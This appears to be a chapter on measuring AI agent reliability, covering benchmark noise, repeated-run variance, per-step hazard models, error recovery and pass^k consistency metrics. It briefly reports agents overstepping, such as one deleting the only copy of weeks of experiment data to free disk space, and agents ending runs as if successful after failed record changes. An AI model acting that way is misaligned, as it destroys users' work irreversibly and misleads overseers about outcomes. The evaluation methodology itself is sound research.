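There are better measurements of the effect of container settings. A container is the isolated environment in which a run takes place, with its own limits on memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a container the moment it exceeded the resources listed for the task, and the loosest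 had no cap. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the loosest, and the infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Those errors explain little of the 6 points. Raising the limit to three times the listed resources cut them to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further increased success by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory made the test easier by letting the agent use approaches that hadn't fitted before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real code, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism until the setups are documented and matched.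 Its engineers also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, but didn't measure this.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to reset the time, memory and processor limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Old tasks can also stop working correctly as the outside software they depend on changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. The audit covered faulty instructions and checks as well as changed environments, so the 12 points can't all be attributed to software changes.

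### How much scores vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm measured the combined variation from sampling, serving and environment when testers repeat a benchmark without changing anything. They tested three models with two scaffolds, running each model at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, for a total of twelve configurations. Each configuration ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

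Many published benchmark scores come from a single pass through the tasks. Across ten passes through the same 500 tasks, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at temperature 0.6, so a developer comparing two single passes could have reported a five-point improvement without changing the agent.

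Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation in scores between passes. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these figures don't show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable. Temperature 0 does delay the first difference between two runs. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56, but at both positions almost all of the agent's decisions are still to come.

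Setting the temperature to 0 also changed the average score for some agents. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 in the same scaffold scored about the same at both of its temperature settings. A tester who picks temperature 0 to reduce randomness may be measuring a noticeably different agent from the one customers will use.

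The study then works out how many passes a fair comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the improvement that the tester wants to detect, each agent needs

n ≥ 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²

passes. For a test at the 5% significance level that detects a real improvement 80% of the time, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

| Improvement to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
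|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 passes | 9 passes | 13 passes |
| 5 points | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |

At the median σ of 1.5, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes, or 18,000 trajectories per agent. The smallest numbers in the table are too low because they are calculated as if the tester knew σ, which can't be estimated from one pass.

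The formula covers only chance variation between repeated passes on the same 500 tasks, so it doesn't show that the better agent would also win on other tasks. It also doesn't correct for an unequal setup. If one agent had more memory than the other, extra passes would just measure the effect of the memory more precisely.

### Freeze it or let it vary

Developers tracing a bug want as little variation as possible. If the refund agent overpays once, they want to reproduce the run, change one thing and see whether the overpayment disappears. If the goal is instead to estimate a rate for the deployed agent, each source of randomness should vary as it will after release. If the shop will run the agent with a fixed memory limit, the test should use that limit, and if real payment requests sometimes time out, some of the test's requests should too.

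A comparison of two versions of an agent should hold some sources of randomness fixed and let others vary. Both versions should face the same tasks, starting records, dates and limits, so that a difference in score reflects the agents. Each should still run several times per task at its deployed sampling settings. Giving both versions the same seed has limited use, because once they produce different text, the same random numbers apply to different choices. Alternating their runs is worthwhile because a temporary slowdown at the provider then affects both.

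| Source | To trace a bug | To compare two versions | To estimate a deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Log the seed and reuse it | Deployed settings, new seed for each run | Deployed settings, new seed for each run |
| Serving | Deterministic mode if available | Same service, alternating runs | Deployed service, on several days and at realistic load |
| Records and dates | Exact state of the failed run | Same starting states for both | Starting states and dates like those of real requests |
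| Tool errors | Replay the recorded responses | Same error rates for both | Error rates from real use |
| Container limits | Same as in the failed run | Same for both | Deployed limits |
| Customer replies | Replay the recorded replies | Same simulated customer | Varied customers, fresh replies |
| Model version | Same as in the failed run | Fixed for the whole test | The released version, with a new test after a change |

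Recorded responses work only while the agent keeps making the same requests. If a repaired agent requests the refund policy where the old one issued a refund, the recording contains no response to that request, and the developers need a working copy of the environment. A later section covers restarting runs from saved states.

A tester can let a source of randomness vary as it does in deployment and still keep some control over it. The order database, for example, should return to a known state before every run, but that state can differ from task to task.

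### How a deterministic test can hide a harm

Suppose the testers remove every source of variation they can. They run the refund agent at temperature 0 on a deterministic server, with recorded data and a payment system that always responds. Each of the 300 tasks then has one trajectory, so its ten runs are identical.

Losing the repeats alone makes rare harm easier to miss. If every task has a 0.1% chance of harm in deployment, 3,000 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful trajectory, while 300 have a 26% chance.

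Temperature 0 makes this worse, because the 300 trajectories aren't a random sample of what the agent does. The agent takes the most likely token at each step, so the test never shows a harm that begins with a less likely one, such as denying a refund request unread, which has a 1.9% chance. Adding similar tasks won't reveal it. Conversely, if the most likely path on a task is harmful, the test records harm every time, even if the deployed agent would often take a safe path. Sampling with one fixed seed is less misleading, because the agent doesn't always take the most likely token, but it still takes only one path per task.

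A frozen environment can hide harms in the same way. Suppose the payment system pays a $40 refund but the confirmation times out. A careless agent tries again and pays twice. If such timeouts affect one run in 1,000 and the agent pays twice in a fifth of them, the shop will make about 200 double refunds in a month of one million runs. That is two in every 10,000 runs, twice the limit in the example safety claim. A test in which the payment system never times out would find no double refunds. Even with realistic timeouts, 3,000 runs would include only about three timeouts, so the testers should also force a few hundred in separate runs and see how often the agent pays twice.

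Deterministic tests are still good at catching changes. If the same inputs produce a different trajectory after someone edits the scaffold, the edit is almost certainly responsible. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic tests for this purpose and for investigating incidents. If the shop releases the agent in a deterministic form, a deterministic test also represents it fairly. Customers' wording and orders will still vary, so the testers would then spend their budget on more tasks instead of repeats.

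### What to log

Without good logs, nobody can tell afterwards which source of randomness produced a difference. Hydari and Iqbal advise recording, for each step, the full context the model received, its output, the action the scaffold parsed from that output, the tool's response, and any retries or blocked actions.

Each run also needs a record of its setup:

- the exact versions of the model, scaffold and tools, and of the simulated customer if there is one
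- the sampling settings and seed that the script sent, and whether the service accepted them
- the starting state of the environment, the date that the agent saw and the real start time
- the container's guaranteed resources, the level at which the system kills it, and the time limit
- for a self-hosted model, the serving software, number format, and type and number of GPUs

Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed resources separately from the limit at which it is killed, because when the two are equal, a brief spike in memory can end a run. Testers should keep the logs of runs that crash this way. If an agent wrongly pays out $300 at step 12 and its container dies at step 13, the harm is already done, but a script that discards every crashed run as an infrastructure error would leave that payment out of the failure rate.

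## Relating failure rates per step to failure rates per trajectory

A log that shows where each harm occurred lets testers calculate a failure rate per step as well as per run. Testers can't work out the run rate from the step rate alone, even though the refund test contains 150,000 steps and only 3,000 runs. The same step rate can occur with very different run rates, because the run rate also depends on whether errors cluster in a few runs, whether the agent recovers from them, and whether runs tend to end before a harm can occur.

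### Independent steps

The simplest model assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it, and that a single error makes the run fail. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, success falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps H at which the success rate drops to s:

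H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, H is 69 steps for a p of 99%, 693 for 99.9% and 6,932 for 99.99%. Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in 2023 for a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

When the failure rate per step is small, the failure rate per run is close to that rate times the number of steps. For the refund agent to do harm in fewer than one run in 10,000, it must do harm in at most two steps in a million.

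Counting steps instead of runs doesn't make the test stronger. If 150,000 independent steps contain no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate per step is about 0.002%. For 50-step runs, that gives an upper bound of about 0.1% per run, the same as the bound calculated directly from 3,000 runs without harm.

### Hazards

Real steps differ in risk. The agent can't overpay anyone by looking up an order, but it can when it issues a refund. The hazard h_t is the probability that the failure first occurs at step t, given that it has not occurred before. The probability that a run of K steps contains a failure is then

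1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K)

This formula holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each hazard is the probability of harm at a step given that the run got there without causing harm. To estimate h₁₂, testers divide the number of runs that first cause harm at step 12 by the number that reach step 12 without having caused any. If 2,950 runs reach step 12 without causing harm and six of them cause harm there, the estimate is about 0.2%.

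Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated hazards from 84,540 runs of an artificial 20-step task. It copies the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed gratification. At each step the agent could take a small reward and end the run, which counted as the failure, or wait for a larger one. The team fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each step:

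ln[h_t / (1 − h_t)] = α_t + βX

Here α_t is the baseline for step t, X describes the test conditions and β measures their effect. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had an early and a late peak. A constant failure rate per step would describe only the first two models well.

### One step rate, two run rates

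Suppose the refund agent has a 0.1% hazard at the first step. If the steps are independent and the hazard stays the same, about 4.9% of 50-step runs are harmful (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

Now suppose 99% of runs carry no risk. In the other 1%, perhaps those where two customers share a name, the agent does harm at 10% of steps. The first-step hazard is still 0.1%, but only 1% × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) = 1.0% of runs are harmful. In a month of one million runs, that is about 10,000 harmful runs instead of 49,000.

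Counting harmful steps would not distinguish these two agents. If runs continue after a harm, both agents average 150 harmful steps in the 150,000-step test. For the first agent they are spread over about 146 runs, and for the second they fall in about 30. The hazards do differ after the first step:

| Step | Hazard with independent steps | Hazard when 1% of runs carry all the risk |
|---|---|---|
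| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.039% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.0006% |

The hazard in the last column falls even though no run becomes safer as it goes on. Risky runs fail early, so they make up a shrinking share of the runs that have not yet failed. The same effect may explain part of the early failures in the marshmallow data. The agent's odds of failing at a given step were 8.65 times as high when it was told to act as a child as when it was told to act as an adult, so runs with the child instruction failed early.

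Extrapolating to other run lengths is just as unreliable. A tester who saw 1.0% of 50-step runs fail and assumed that steps fail independently would predict failure rates of 0.1% for five-step runs and 2.0% for 100-step runs. If the risk is instead concentrated in 1% of runs, the true rates are 0.4% and 1.0%.

Without an assumption about how steps depend on each other, step rates give only a wide range for the run rate, the probability that a run contains at least one harmful step. If q_t is the probability that step t is harmful, averaged over everything that could have happened earlier in the run, then the run rate is at least the largest q_t and at most the sum of all of them. For a run of 50 steps, each with a 0.1% probability of harm, the run rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Testers who want the run rate should therefore count harmful runs, and use the step data to find where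 in the run the risk lies.

### Errors that an agent can undo

The formula pⁿ treats every error as final, which is right for an irreversible harm such as emailing a customer's address to a stranger. In survival analysis, the statistical study of the time until an event, such a harm is an absorbing state, meaning that a run that enters it never leaves. But an agent that looks up the wrong order can notice the mistake and still finish the task correctly. When agents can recover from errors like this, the formula overstates the failure rate.

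An agent can complete its task without undoing damage it did along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The paper's audit of its trajectories flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible.

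### Competing endings

A run can end in success, or the agent can stop safely because it can't do the task. Either ending removes the chance of a later harm. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives each ending its own hazard. Write s for success, g for a safe stop and e for harm, and let h = s + g + e. If these hazards are constant, the share of runs that end in harm within K steps is

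(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose a version of the refund agent can finish at any step up to a limit of 50, with per-step hazards of 4% for success, 1% for a safe stop and 0.1% for harm. By the limit, 72.7% of runs have succeeded, 18.2% have stopped safely, 1.8% have done harm and 7.3% are still going. A tester who used only the harm hazard would calculate a harm rate of 4.9%, which is the rate for an agent that never succeeds or stops safely before the limit.

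The chance of harm within a fixed number of steps depends on the size of the success and harm hazards as well as the balance between them. In Bouke's example, success and harm are equally likely at each step. If both hazards are 1%, 9.2% of runs end in harm within ten steps, and if both are 10%, 44.6% do.

The 7.3% of runs that exhaust their budget of 50 steps do no harm in those steps, but nobody knows how they would have ended. Statisticians call such observations censored. With a higher step limit, some of these runs would succeed and others would do harm, so raising the limit can never lower the share of harmful runs. If the shop could accept harm in at most 1% of runs, the formula would give a limit of 13 steps, assuming that the agent behaves the same when it has fewer steps left. Published results often lack the data for this calculation. Of 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke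 audited, 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed.

Infrastructure can also end a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned 58 published runs of one multi-agent system and found 26 that had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those crashed runs, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

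### A model with recovery

A run is often contaminated before it fails, meaning that its context contains an error that could cause a failure later. For example, the refund agent might open the wrong customer's order at step 8. Nobody has lost anything yet, but the wrong order is now in the context and could lead to a wrong refund at step 20 unless the agent notices.

Let a be the probability that a clean run becomes contaminated at the next step. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r and fails with probability f. If C, D and H are the shares of runs that are clean, contaminated and failed after step t, the shares after the next step are

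clean: (1 − a)C + rD

contaminated: aC + (1 − r − f)D

failed: H + fD

Take a = 3%, f = 1% and r = 10%, and assume that a clean run can't fail without becoming contaminated first. After one step, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. After two, 94.39% are clean, 5.58% are contaminated and 0.03% have failed. Repeating the calculation for 50 steps gives a failure rate of 8.9%. The result depends heavily on recovery:

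| Recovery rate per step | Runs that fail within 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 2.6% |

In every row, 78% of runs contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). A tester who treated every mistake as fatal would estimate a 78% failure rate, almost nine times the true rate in the middle row.

Contamination also makes the hazard rise during a run. With a 10% recovery rate, the hazard is zero at the first step and reaches about 0.2% by step 20, as more runs become contaminated. Measuring only the early steps would therefore underestimate the risk, whereas it would overestimate the risk in the example with 1% risky runs.

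### How often errors spread and how often agents recover

Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes to test whether they lead to more mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked for a running total as new words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models almost always got the first step right. Even so, the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

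The team then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was, even for models with over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect when the history was correct. Because the experimenters set the error rate themselves, this is good evidence that past errors cause new ones. But Qwen3 models that reason before they answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they recalculated without looking back. An agent whose earlier mistakes have changed a database can't avoid their effects by ignoring its past answers, since the wrong record is still there when it looks again.

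Rahman and colleagues studied mistakes that arose naturally. They collected 2,518 runs in which models from several companies did software engineering, computer use or scientific analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

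Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if no error caused another. Suppose 95% of runs are on easy tasks, where 2% of steps are wrong, and 5% are on hard tasks, where 65% are wrong, and steps within each run are independent. In the pooled data, the next step would be wrong 3.2% of the time after a correct step and 42% after a wrong one. The study has other evidence that errors spread. Language models used to trace the origin of each mistake classified 42% of mistakes in the first third of a run as consequences of earlier ones, and 61% in the last third, but the classifications from two such models agreed only moderately.

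After a first mistake, 30.5% of the runs still solved their task, including 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing software test reveals an error that the agent missed. The refund agent would get little such feedback, since a payment system accepts a $300 refund just as it accepts a $40 one.

Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems to study what happens between the first error and the end of the run. In the runs where the position could be measured, the error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. No response fully removed the error. Agents often changed their next action but kept the false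 belief that caused the problem, so the problem came back.

That last finding is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded, so its run would not have been in the sample. The annotations are also only a rough guide to where errors begin. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of those runs. Some mismatch is expected, because an error can begin before the step that decides the outcome.

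Estimating a recovery rate requires a sample that includes successful runs. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, had a language model judge all the runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two tool-use benchmarks. The agent later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, it corrected 17.5% of wrong steps, but it corrected every error in only 3.4% of the runs that had errors. Wrong steps made up 28.7% of all steps on those tasks, so a typical run had several to fix. A larger model would probably do better.

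None of these figures can serve as r in the three-state model, because r applies to each step of a contaminated run, while the published rates apply to whole runs or to errors that an agent corrects at any later time. The 60% chance of a correct step after a wrong one doesn't measure r either, because the agent can take a correct step while the wrong order is still in its context. To estimate r, testers have to record when each run becomes contaminated and when it recovers, fails or ends.

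### Do hazards fall during a task?

The best-known measure of how agents cope with long tasks has led to a dispute about hazard rates. The measure, a model's 50% time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the time humans typically take for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers estimate it by running the model on many tasks and plotting its success rate against human time.

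Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that these data fit a constant hazard rate well, measured per minute of the time a human takes on the task. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of T minutes completes a task that takes a human t minutes with probability 0.5^(t/T). This has the same form as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew that hypothesis. He now accepted a better fit from the Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

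S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is the constant-hazard curve, and with κ below 1 the hazard falls as t grows. The new fits gave κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The two curves differ most when people need high reliability. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of up to nine minutes, while κ = 0.6 lowers that limit to about 31 seconds. On 40-hour tasks, however, κ = 0.6 predicts 20% success and a constant hazard predicts 6%.

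Either curve may correctly describe success rates across tasks. But Ord also read the second as showing that hazards decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling curve of this kind can't show such a decline.

The proof starts from the curve that METR fits, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1 or less, the curve is a weighted average of constant-hazard curves. This is easy to check for β = 1. Give each task a constant hazard λ, and let λ vary between tasks with density T·e^(−Tλ). The average success rate at length t is

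∫ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−Tλ) dλ = T/(T + t) = 1/(1 + t/T)

which is exactly METR's curve. For smaller β, Zhao uses a theorem of Sergei Bernstein: a curve that starts at 1 and whose successive derivatives alternate in sign is always an average of exponential curves. The Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less is such an average too.

The explanation is the same as for the refund agent with 1% risky runs. The agent succeeds on hard tasks only when they are short, so at longer lengths most of the remaining successes come from easy tasks. The pooled hazard therefore falls even if the hazard within every task is constant. Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard. A Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

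The hazard within a task could even be rising. Let the success probability on a task be exp(−Z(t/c)ᵏ), where Z is the task's difficulty, c sets the time scale and k sets the shape of the hazard. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao shows that every k at or above β can produce the same curve, given the right spread of difficulty. If β is 0.8, k could be 0.8, 1 or 2, and we could not tell which by running more tasks once each.

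### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice gives testers a second curve, the probability that both runs succeed. (The next section covers this as a measure of consistency.) If one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/c)ᵏ), two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/c)ᵏ). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long, so the distance between the two curves reveals k. For an agent with a 60-minute horizon, both runs succeed half the time on tasks of

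- 25 minutes if the hazard is falling, with k = 0.8
- 30 minutes if it is constant
- 42 minutes if it is rising, with k = 2.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the leading models, the intervals indicated a rising hazard in all five cases in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. This result is fragile, because the counts fell to three of five and none of ten when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length and that repeated runs are independent. Runs launched together may share a server problem, and such dependence would make the hazard appear to rise. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, he still found a rising hazard for all five models in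 the older release, but for only three of the five he could analyse in the newer one.

### The same task at two lengths

Even a clear result from repeated runs would only describe how success differs between short and long tasks. Reading it as a hazard within a task requires assuming that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as risky as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has only one length. Zhao proves that if the results are compatible with the assumption, no analysis of final outcomes can show that it is false. The results are compatible whenever success falls with length, because a single survival curve can then be drawn through them.

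Testers can check the assumption by giving an agent the same task at two lengths and recording whether it is still correct after the same number of steps. Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 plus 24 more. Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning turned on, did 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. There were also more errors on the shared steps of the longer version in three other experiments, which used new chains. In one of these, with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between 48-step and 96-step chains was 31.5 percentage points.

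For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt, although it added only 144 tokens. The model was therefore at a disadvantage before it reached the extra steps. The tasks were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but the results show that the assumption can fail.

Another check uses tasks of only one length, so it doesn't depend on comparing short tasks with long ones. If the average hazard doesn't rise during a run, one run should get through all 48 steps at least as often as two separate runs both get through the first 24. In the first experiment, the rate for single runs was 49.5 percentage points lower than the rate for pairs, so risk built up faster in the second half for at least some of the chains.

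The shop's testers could build such pairs from their own tasks. In the short version, the customer asks only about the broken lamp. In the long version, the opening message also lists three other problems to handle afterwards. The testers would compare how often the agent picks the wrong item or misreads the policy before it issues the lamp refund in each version. These errors are common enough to compare in a few hundred runs, unlike the rare harms they can lead to.

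Testing a long task one stage at a time can underestimate its failure rate if every stage begins from a clean state. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to about that of a short chain.

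## Measuring consistency with repeated runs of the same task

Testers need measures of consistency because an average success rate can't show whether an agent fails on a few tasks every time or on every task occasionally. One of several such measures is the probability that two runs of a task both succeed, which Zhao used to study hazards.

### Three success rates

Write p for the probability that one run of a given task succeeds. If the runs are independent, then for that task

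pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark score averages one of these probabilities over all the tasks.

If the test tasks resemble real requests, pass@1 estimates the share of customers the refund agent will serve correctly when it runs once per request.

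The shop would care about pass@k only if it could make several attempts, recognise a good one and discard the rest. A programmer can do this by running automatic tests on several versions of a program. The shop can't discard a failed attempt by the refund agent so easily, because the agent may already have paid out $300. The shop might also not notice the failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes. In 67% of the failed runs it analysed, the agent had made a tool call meant to change a record, got no error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally.

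The metric pass^k measures the chance that an agent gets the same task right in all k runs. This matters if many customers have the same problem, or if the agent does the same job every night. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, which is right only if all eight bring the same task. If each brings a task drawn at random, the chance is pass@1 to the eighth power.

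### Estimating them from repeated runs

Nobody knows p, so testers run the task n times and count the successes, c. The unbiased estimates, which are right on average over many repetitions of the test, are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose the refund agent solves a task in seven of ten runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of them, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. All three failed in only one, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%.

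Putting the observed rate of 0.7 straight into the definitions overestimates pass^k and underestimates pass@k on average. Here it gives 34.3% for pass^3 and 97.3% for pass@3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) demonstrated the underestimate and used the unbiased formula for pass@k instead. The formula works because any three of the ten runs are themselves three independent runs. For pass^3, each group of three has a probability p³ of containing only successes, so the share of the 120 groups that do is also p³ on average.

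The shortcut can noticeably change the estimate. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times and used the shortcut to estimate pass^20, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with a failure and so can't separate weak models. They reported 30.6% for GPT-5.4. The model solved 128 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, so the unbiased estimate is 25.2%.

The unbiased formulas don't work when k is larger than n, because it's impossible to choose, say, 20 runs from ten. No other formula based on n runs is unbiased in this case either, because the average value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p of degree n or less, which can't equal pᵏ for every p. The shortcut still produces a number, but it can be badly wrong. If ten runs of the broken-lamp task all succeed, it gives a pass^100 of 100%. An agent with a 95% success rate on that task would pass all ten runs 60% of the time, but its true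 pass^100 is 0.6%.

Even when k is only slightly smaller than n, the estimate for one task is very unstable. With ten runs and k = 8, it can take only four values:

| Successes in ten runs | Estimated pass^8 | Chance of this result if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% |

The estimates average out to the true value of 16.8%, but *AgentWorld* uses the 2.2% from a single set of ten runs as the agent's pass^8. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes much of this noise, and the next section covers how to calculate the rest.

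These measures also require a yes/no result for each run, so if a test gives graded scores, the choice of pass mark affects the outcome. Ye and colleagues found that their ranking of models by pass^3 changed little when they moved the pass mark from 0.75 to 0.70 or 0.80, but considerably more at 0.90.

### The same average with different consistency

Each task's success rate must be raised to the power k before averaging over tasks. Averaging first would give the same score to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task and an agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, even though the second is more consistent.

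| | pass@1 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success on every task | 80% | 17% | Over 99.99% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives 17% for both agents, which is wrong for one of them. In general, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k, and the two are equal only if every task has the same success rate. For k = 2, the difference between them is the variance of the success rate across tasks.

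Real models differ in the same way. Li and colleagues published these results, in which crashes and other system errors count as failures:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

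Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it solved in every run and more than twice as many that it never solved. A company could find many of the tasks Opus 5 never solves in testing and send similar requests to its staff. GPT-5.4's results on most tasks vary from run to run, so it is harder to know which requests to keep away from the agent.

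Testers comparing two versions of an agent can also look at which tasks had different results. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks that became fully reliable with the number that stopped being fully reliable. The paper also compares each task's success counts across the two versions, which can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two.

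### τ-bench

The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra. The agent gets a set of tools and a policy document, a language model plays the customer, and a check of the database's final state decides whether the run succeeded. In the original tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

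These figures are now out of date. Sierra later reported that the best models were passing 80% on single runs of the retail tasks. The measure has spread to other fields, but single-run scores remain common, as Bjarnason and colleagues complain.

### The Princeton reliability project

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) is the broadest attempt to track consistency over time. The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it, and then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, injected tool errors and changed data formats.

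Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order and cost about the same.
- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that the agent keeps after rewording, tool errors or format changes.
- Predictability covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
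- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

The overall score averages the first three. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the refund agent's main risk.

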